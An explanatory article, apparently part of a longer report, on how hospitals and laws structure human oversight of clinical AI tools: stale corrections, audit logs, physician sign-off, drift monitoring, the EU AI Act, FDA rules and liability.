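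The higher rate of new problems after a correction does not mean that patients would be safer without one. Only problems unrelated to the original error counted as new, so repeating a dangerous mistake did not raise the rate. A fairer measure is how often the error was gone and the next decision was defensible, with nothing potentially unsafe in it. This happened in 56.0% of cases after structured corrections and 15.0% after bare rejections.

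But the recovery often did not last. After a structured correction, only 39.6% of runs resolved the error with a defensible decision and had no new unsafe problem within two stages. In another 21.4%, the system fixed the error but then had a new problem. The error seemed repaired in 73.6% of runs, so a physician who stopped checking once it had gone would have missed a new problem in 29% of those runs (21.4 / 73.6).

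The study is a preprint, and its feedback was somewhat artificial. Human raters confirmed only 84 of the 150 errors that a language model had identified, so the system may not have needed correction in the other cases. The advantage of corrections over bare rejections was similar among the confirmed errors, at 54 percentage points. A language model also drafted the corrections. Raters considered 72% of them valid and thought 9% introduced a new risk. A cardiologist might write better corrections but, when busy, might write little more than a bare rejection.

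The experiment also tested only how AI systems respond to feedback, not whether physicians notice errors. If a physician noticed half of the errors and gave a reasoned correction each time, the expected share resolved would be 0.5 × 73.6% + 0.5 × 24.0%, or about 49%. Some physicians in earlier trials accepted planted errors, which suggests that noticing errors may be harder than correcting them.

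### How a correction goes stale

A physician's correction is based on the evidence available at the time. New results can change the right course of action, but the old correction stays in the system's input unless someone removes it. Language models can be influenced by an earlier estimate that the current data don't support, and a correction may influence them even more because it reads as an instruction.

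The audit offers some evidence of this. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection. These shares equal roughly 6 and 3 of every 100 runs, so unsupported claims account for only about 4 of the 10.5 percentage points between the two rates of new problems. The size of that gap is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 19.1 points. Chen and colleagues say that faulty corrections rarely caused the new problems, but if 9% of corrections introduced a risk, they could explain much of the gap. To separate the causes, researchers would have to trace each new mistake to the text it came from.

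*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patient who had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after gallbladder removal. Their AI system, Decision2Care, estimated the probability of a pulmonary embolism at 5% from the history, 45% after an abdominal CT scan and 96% after a chest CT scan. The patient did have an embolism.

Suppose an AI system recommended a blood thinner at the start, and a physician corrected it because the patient may be bleeding after surgery and is unlikely to have a clot. In this example, with invented values, a blood thinner does two units of good to a patient with a clot and, while bleeding is possible, three units of harm to a patient without one. The treatment threshold is then a clot probability of 3 / (3 + 2) = 60%. If the abdominal scan rules out bleeding, the harm falls to one unit and the threshold to 1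 / (1 + 2) = 33%.

| Evidence so far | Probability of embolism | Treatment threshold | Correction against a blood thinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5% | 60% | Right |
| Abdominal CT | 45% | 33% | Out of date |
| Chest CT | 96% | 33% | Dangerous |

The correction was right when the physician wrote it. After the abdominal scan, the probability of a clot is higher and the threshold for treatment is lower, so the physician should withdraw the correction without waiting for the chest scan. A system that still followed it after the chest scan would leave an almost certain embolism untreated. The physician could reduce this risk by stating the condition in the correction, as in "No blood thinner until the abdominal scan has ruled out bleeding, then reassess."

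### Recording the evidence and probabilities at each stage

To withdraw a correction at the right time, a physician needs to know which evidence it depended on. A language model can explain its decisions in words, but the explanation may omit the findings that led to them. Decision2Care uses a model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to set questions, such as which diagnosis is correct or whether to order a particular test now, without writing text. A separate program then applies fixed rules, such as carrying out the most probable action and ordering a test if the probability that it is needed reaches 50%. The log records each question, the evidence available at the time, the probability of every option and the rule applied.

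Bao and colleagues tested the system on records of 546 emergency admissions for 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% of cases correctly in a median of 2.2 seconds per case, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for language-model agents that took more than 90 seconds. Because the system is fast, a reviewer can remove a test result, run the case again and see whether the diagnosis changes. In 37 patients with pancreatitis, removing two pancreatic enzyme results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source of information made no difference. Such a test is better evidence of what a diagnosis depends on than the system's own explanation would be.

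The researchers also flagged any diagnosis with a confidence below 70% for review by a clinician. Of the 277 flagged diagnoses, 67 were wrong, so a clinician would have checked about three correct diagnoses for each incorrect one. Of the 269 unflagged diagnoses, only four were wrong. In all four, a single imaging report had pushed the confidence above the cut-off. One patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system had not ordered the enzyme tests. When the researchers added one of the enzyme results from the record, the system kept the wrong diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 62%, low enough to flag the case for review.

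Confidence in a diagnosis is a poor guide to the safety of the rest of the plan. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, many runs with an acceptable final diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision, often an omission. Decision2Care's log records tests that the system considered but did not order, so it can reveal some omissions, but only of tests that were among the system's options. The evaluation used past records, and Bao and colleagues have not established that the confidence figures are well calibrated or tested whether clinicians would use the log to spot errors or withdraw old corrections.

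### Physician sign-off before advice reaches the patient

A log helps someone find an error but does not stop the error from reaching the patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement in which a physician must approve all individual advice before the patient receives it. G-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, questioned patient actors by text without giving them a diagnosis or treatment plan, and a second AI agent screened its messages for such advice. G-AMIE then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician could read the conversation, edit both documents and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

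The physicians sent 93.3% of G-AMIE's messages across 60 scenarios, with or without edits. Oversight took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants questioned the same actors without AI, and the same kind of overseer reviewed their work. Independent physicians rated the combined result favourably in 68.3% of scenarios with G-AMIE, 35.0% with the early-career physicians and 43.3% with the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

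The human check did less well, with the independent physicians approving of the overseer's decision in only half of the G-AMIE scenarios. They most often complained that the notes were poorly edited. Edits improved the quality of G-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. Some of this may be a matter of style, because overseers often shortened the system's long notes, for instance by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis. Interviews and a review of the edits suggested that overseers also consistently corrected wrong or fabricated details from G-AMIE, which these ratings may not reflect. The overseers found the reviewing demanding and wanted a more flexible way to contact the patient.

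Physicians who sign off on a plan must also add whatever the AI left out, and they forget things too. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios. A language model rated 50.5% of the plans written without AI as following published guidance, compared with 70.0% of those written with AI recommendations. The improvement came mostly from fewer omissions. AI can therefore remind physicians of steps they missed, but it doesn't help when both miss the same step.

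G-AMIE's overseers signed off once, after the conversation had ended. If a blood test came back the next day, the approved message could be out of date, just as an old correction can be, and the design had no step for returning the case to the physician. Live supervision avoids this problem during the conversation. On the telehealth platform Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can take over (Vedadi et al.). This takes much more of the physicians' time, and the supervision still stops when the conversation ends.

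### Triggers for renewed review

A hospital can't have a physician watch every AI system continuously, so it needs rules for when someone must review a case again. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) used fixed rules for stopping a conversation. Patients chatted with the AI, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent care visit while a physician watched by screen sharing. The physician had to interrupt if there was an immediate concern that someone would come to harm, if the conversation was significantly distressing the patient, if the AI's part in it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The rule about clinical harm works only if the physician notices the AI's error.

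Software can apply a numerical rule such as Decision2Care's 70% cut-off without anyone watching. But a confidence cut-off doesn't show when a correction has expired, because a system can report high confidence while following outdated instructions. A trigger for detecting expiry has to refer to the facts behind the correction. In the embolism example, the physician could have attached two triggers to the correction: the arrival of the abdominal scan, and any estimate above 30% for a clot. Either one would have returned the case for review before the chest scan.

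When a trigger fires, the software could hold new orders for a blood thinner and prompt the physician to renew, change or withdraw the correction. It should not simply delete the correction, because the AI system might return to its original error before anyone has reviewed the case. Holding orders is safe only if the physician responds quickly, since delaying treatment for an embolism can also do harm.

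Omissions need a different trigger, because a test that nobody orders produces no result to set off an alert. A time limit can catch some omissions, for example by prompting a review if the patient has not improved by the day treatment should have worked. Planned discharge is another sensible point for a review, because many decisions just before it were potentially unsafe in the Chinese cases.

Each trigger adds work. The Chinese admissions averaged 4.8 stages, so a review at every stage would mean almost five reviews per patient, many of them for plans that needed no change. Physicians who received too many requests might start approving them without reading, as they do with false sepsis alerts. None of these studies tested whether triggers catch stale corrections in time. To find out, researchers could adapt the feedback experiment by giving a system the same correction with and without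 an expiry condition, then comparing its decisions after the next results arrive.

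## What hospitals and the law require of human oversight

A physician who checks AI advice sees one patient at a time and cannot tell from a single case if a tool misses 20% of infections rather than the 10% its developer reported. A hospital has the records of thousands of patients and controls the software, so it can test a tool before anyone relies on it, compare its estimates with what happened to patients, and switch it off.

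### Testing a model silently

A hospital can first run a model silently on its own patients, as researchers did with Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham and Tufts Medicine. The hospital can then measure the model's accuracy and count the alerts staff would have received before the scores influence anyone's care.

The test has to run until it includes enough cases. Suppose 3% of patients develop sepsis and the model catches 60% of them. After 1,000 patients, the hospital has about 30 sepsis cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 42% to 78%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side takes about 370 cases, or more than 12,000 patients. A small hospital would probably have to pool its results with other hospitals.

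A tool's overall accuracy also depends on which diseases a hospital sees. Decision2Care was right in 86.5% of its test cases, but Bao and colleagues report that its accuracy was 99.9% for appendicitis, the most common disease in the sample, 77.7% for gallbladder inflammation and 45.7% for pneumonia. If the 12 diseases had been equally common, overall accuracy would have been 79%. Some of the figures for individual diseases are based on very few patients (seven for one type of brain haemorrhage), which is another reason for a hospital to collect its own accuracy figures.

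A model can also be well calibrated overall and wrong for particular groups. In this invented example, the model gives every patient a 20% risk:

| Group | Patients | Patients with the disease | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 144 | 18% |
| B | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

With a treatment threshold of 25%, doctors who followed the model would leave everyone in group B untreated, although the group's average risk is above the threshold. The hospital can find this error only if it checks the groups separately and has enough patients in each. With 200 patients in group B, the confidence interval for the group's average risk runs from 22% to 34%, which excludes the predicted 20%. With 50 patients, it would run from about 16% to 40%, and the hospital couldn't tell the error from chance.

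A silent test can't show how clinicians will use the scores, so a hospital whose model passes still has to monitor what happens once the scores appear on screen.

### Watching for drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time. The simplest check compares the number of events the model predicted with the number that occurred. If a month's risk estimates add up to 50 expected deteriorations and 65 patients deteriorate, the model may have started to underestimate risk. Chance alone gives this count a standard deviation of about seven, so 65 is about two standard deviations above the expected number. That justifies a closer look but not an immediate shutdown. If a hospital investigated every monthly count more than two standard deviations from the expected number, it would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm a year, even with a perfect model.

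Once staff act on the scores, fewer events than the model predicted may mean that the alerts are working or that the model now overestimates risk. The hospital can check the inputs for problems, such as a sudden rise in missing lactate results, which suggests a fault in the data. It can also compare wards that use the alerts with similar wards that don't, though these are often hard to find.

Performance can change in a day when a supplier replaces the underlying model. Bao and colleagues ran Decision2Care with three different decision models and left everything else the same. Replacing the original with a Qwen model raised overall accuracy only from 86.5% to 87.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, but accuracy for gallbladder inflammation rose from 77.7% to 87.8%. The overall figure could equally hide a ten-point loss in one disease. A hospital therefore needs notice of updates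 and should repeat at least part of the silent test after each one.

### Why an override rate says little

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override a tool. Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an override always turns a wrong recommendation into a right decision and a correct recommendation into a wrong decision.

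| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 40 | 180 |

Following every recommendation would have led to 100 wrong decisions. The physicians at hospital A made fewer than half as many, while those at hospital B made nearly twice as many and would have done as well by overriding at random. A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the two hospitals apart. A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, as when the US radiologists rejected fewer of an AI's positive results in their second year.

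Judging oversight requires checking whether the recommendations were right, including the accepted ones. At hospital A, a reviewer who read all 100 overrides would find the 20 unjustified ones but miss the 20 wrong recommendations that physicians accepted. Those 20 are among 900 acceptances, so a random sample of 100 acceptances would include about two of them. Reviewers can find more by starting with patients who came back within a few days or needed intensive care.

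Neither review identifies the patients for whom the tool gave no warning, because there was no alert to override. To find them, the hospital has to check what the tool showed beforehand for every patient who developed sepsis. Many hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality conferences. Bao and colleagues describe how clinicians at these conferences discuss missed diagnoses by asking what was known at each step and why someone did or did not order a test. To include an AI tool in that discussion, the hospital needs a record of what the tool displayed, which version was running and, ideally, what the physician thought before seeing its output.

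The hospital should also decide in advance what result would lead it to switch the tool off, who can do so at night, and what will replace it. Staff who have relied on sepsis alerts for a year may take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well, so switching the tool off without telling them could be more dangerous than leaving a poor model running.

### What the EU AI Act requires

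The EU AI Act requires some human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that will cover most AI used in diagnosis. It divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, and the deployer, here the hospital.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's duties on oversight. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The table lists what overseers must be able to do, with a sepsis model as the example.

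| An overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot faults | Know that only about one alert in nine is correct |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Examine the patient before accepting an alert |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Decline to order antibiotics after an alert |
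| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch off the alerts and tell the wards to return to manual checks |

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument. The wording on automation bias is particularly weak. The provider must enable people to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, and might claim to have done so with a paragraph in the manual. The results from the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness doesn't remove the bias. Article 14 doesn't require the provider to show that overseers catch errors, and it doesn't require a second opinion on medical decisions. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition.

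Article 14 also doesn't require a way to tell the system why its output was wrong, although rejecting outputs without explanation did little to correct AI systems in the experiment with staged hospital cases.

The hospital's own duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A hospital must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
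- make sure that the input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them

"Authority" and "support" may be the most useful words in the list. A nurse who isn't allowed to silence a faulty alert lacks authority. The article sets no limit on workload, but a nurse who receives 24 false alerts for every correct one arguably lacks support.

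These duties are close to what a careful hospital would do anyway, but many hospitals are not ready for them. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared. They propose a ten-step plan that starts with an inventory of every AI system in the hospital and includes technical validation at each site. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

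Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. Most diagnostic tools come under the Act as medical devices instead, so this duty does not cover them. Article 27 also limits the fundamental rights impact assessment to Annex III systems, although Dennstädt and colleagues present it as mandatory for healthcare facilities.

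### When the EU rules apply to medical devices

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, the deadline Dennstädt and colleagues still give. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI then postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

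| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A diagnostic tool normally falls under the later date. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), that date applies when the tool is a medical device or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment. An emergency triage tool could meet both descriptions in the table, in which case its provider would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

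Whether a tool is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. A general chatbot that its developer does not offer for diagnosis would probably fall outside these rules, even if doctors use it for diagnosis every day. A hospital that adapts the chatbot for diagnosis and puts it into service may take on a provider's duties.

The duties due to apply in 2028 may still change. Device manufacturers had wanted to leave the high-risk regime altogether, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 kept them in it. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. It also softened the general training duty, so that providers and deployers must take measures to support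 "AI literacy" among their staff but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

A separate December 2025 proposal to revise device law goes further. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that it would move medical devices to a different part of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements would apply to them only if the Commission adopted a further act to that effect. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission to write rules adapted to medical AI, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament expected to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with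 the member states.

Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, cite an earlier Commission study that put the cost of compliance at up to €29,277 a year for one AI system, plus €16,800 to €23,000 for certification. A small company that must satisfy two overlapping laws may well give up on a useful tool. But TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, though the warning may still be right. For oversight, it matters most whether the adapted rules keep the substance of Article 14, because device law deals with the safety and performance of the product and gives less attention to whether users can notice its mistakes.

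### When US software escapes device rules

US federal law begins with a different question, which is whether the software is a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
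3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that fails any one of the conditions, and may require evidence that it is safe and effective. The first condition alone excludes the chest X-ray model and the lung clot detector from the exemption.

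The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software lost the exemption if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

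The FDA expects developers to meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, what data it uses, how its method works and how well it performed in tests. The clinician should also be able to see which of a patient's data were missing or unusual. A tool that predicts the culture result for the woman with urinary symptoms would need to show that it had used her dipstick result.

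Time-critical software fails the fourth condition because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA also expects automation bias to be stronger under time pressure. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA listed software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm as an example of a device. A tool that suggests tests for a stable outpatient could be exempt even if it uses the same kind of model.

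This distinction is sensible, but the condition concerns what clinicians could review rather than what they actually do. The Danish physicians counted the dipstick twice despite a reminder on every screen. The condition is also hard to apply to a language model, which can always produce a readable explanation, even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A developer can therefore gain an exemption by providing information that may not help anyone detect an error.

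Two other federal rules apply whether or not the FDA regulates a tool. The first, issued by the Department of Health and Human Services, requires developers of certified electronic record systems to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including the training data, tests of validity and fairness, and plans for updates. A hospital that buys a sepsis model with its record system needs this information to plan a silent test. In December 2025, the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

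The other rule implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Checking inputs would not reveal the error in the example with groups A and B, where the model gave everyone the same estimate. The general ban on discrimination is broader, but a hospital will notice such an error only if it checks outcomes by group.

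States have added their own rules, and several rely mainly on review by a professional. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about its use. In California, health insurers cannot let AI alone decide that care is not medically necessary; a physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. Another California law requires clinics to label messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them.

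### Does human review make a flawed tool acceptable?

In California, a professional's review removes the need to notify the patient. Under the Cures Act, the possibility of review can exempt a tool from device regulation. Legal 500 reports that some European assessments did not treat an AI scribe, which turns a recorded consultation into notes, as a medical device when it only wrote a first draft for the doctor to confirm. Authorities now seem to be moving towards a stricter view. In each case, the law accepts less protection of another kind because a person will check the result, so a weak check leaves the patient less protected.

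In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, compared 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising which outputs are wrong. He also argues that the policies nevertheless make it acceptable for agencies to adopt flawed tools, and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to frontline workers who didn't choose the tool and can't change it.

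Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. If it couldn't do both, it shouldn't use the tool. A hospital following this approach would test its clinicians together with the software. The clinicians could work at their normal pace through old cases with known outcomes, some of which contain wrong AI advice, and the hospital could count how many errors they catch.

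His evidence comes largely from settings such as criminal courts. Medicine may suit oversight better, because doctors can examine the patient, order another test and often learn within days whether they were right, whereas a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. But a nurse with a long list of sepsis alerts is in much the same position as an official with a long list of scores.

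*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that oversight may get worse as systems improve, because people trust accurate systems more and so catch fewer of their failures. The post says Article 14 does not acknowledge this problem, which is a little unfair because the article names automation bias, but the post is right that the article offers no solution. Patients can still be safer with less effective oversight if the tool itself makes fewer errors. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and physicians catch 60% of its errors, so 4% of patients receive wrong advice that nobody corrects. If a better tool is wrong in 4% of cases and physicians catch only 20% of its errors, the figure falls to 3.2%. The danger is in still relying on those physicians to catch errors when the tool fails in an unfamiliar way.

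Bignami and colleagues defend human review of diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions, with more review where an error could do more harm. They accept that checking every output is neither practical nor necessary. They also describe review by clinicians as a safeguard against automation bias, which is hard to accept as it stands because the reviewers are themselves prone to that bias. Review might offer some protection if clinicians form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, but it might add little if they only approve that answer.

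A better defence of human oversight is that physicians know things that aren't in the record, such as a patient's remark that she can't return on Thursday. Besides accuracy, patients may also want someone who can explain a decision, take their objections seriously and change the plan. Physicians have a professional duty to do this, and hospitals can hold them to it.

These points support giving physicians a real part in the decision, but not treating a signature as proof of safety. Green and his critics could agree on much of this. They mainly disagree about what to do when nobody has tested the review. Green would keep the tool out of use. A hospital with too few doctors may reply that its patients would then get slower care or none. The Kenyan trial gives that reply some support, because the tool did not cause a large net increase in treatment failures.

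### Who is liable for a wrong estimate

If a physician reviews 40 AI recommendations a day for 220 days a year, and 1% contain a serious error, the physician will face 88 serious errors a year. Catching 80% of them would be an excellent result by the standards of the experiments, but the physician would still miss about 18. If the law treats each miss as the physician's fault, the physician is liable for the effects of an error rate that only the developer can reduce.

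US malpractice law usually asks whether the physician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. AI advice complicates this, because a jury may blame a physician for following it or for ignoring it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors and judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the AI's advice than for rejecting it when it recommended standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave no comparable protection. Participants read short cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation. Still, a physician who expects such verdicts has little reason to override conventional advice, even when something about the patient suggests it is wrong.

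The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, has a policy on AI that would place liability on whoever is best able to know a system's risks and to prevent harm through its design, validation and use. Under the policy, developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for failures of those systems. If a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a tool, and this prevents the physicians from reducing the risk, the hospital or insurer should be liable.

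In practice, this would divide responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the clinician according to what went wrong. For example, a tool might miss a woman's infection. If the developer knew that the tool performed poorly in patients with diabetes and didn't disclose it, the developer should bear most of the cost. If the hospital skipped the local test that would have revealed the problem, the hospital should bear some of the cost. If her doctor saw a high fever and sent her home because the tool showed a low risk, the doctor shares the blame. The principle is reasonable because it gives each party a reason to prevent the errors it can prevent, although the AMA represents physicians and has an interest in moving liability elsewhere.

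It would be harder to apply when a case has several causes, and contracts can undermine it. A vendor may disclaim responsibility for clinical decisions and require the hospital to have a physician approve every output. The physician's approval then shifts blame away from the vendor, as Green describes. Denmark avoids part of the problem by compensating injured patients without blaming individual doctors, but such a scheme needs another way to make developers and hospitals correct their errors.

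The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the developer was negligent. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive doesn't determine whether the doctor or the hospital was also at fault.

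All of these schemes depend on evidence of what the tool displayed, which version produced it and what the physician knew at the time. Patients often bring claims years after treatment, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, may be unable to show whether its physician, its procedures or the software was at fault.
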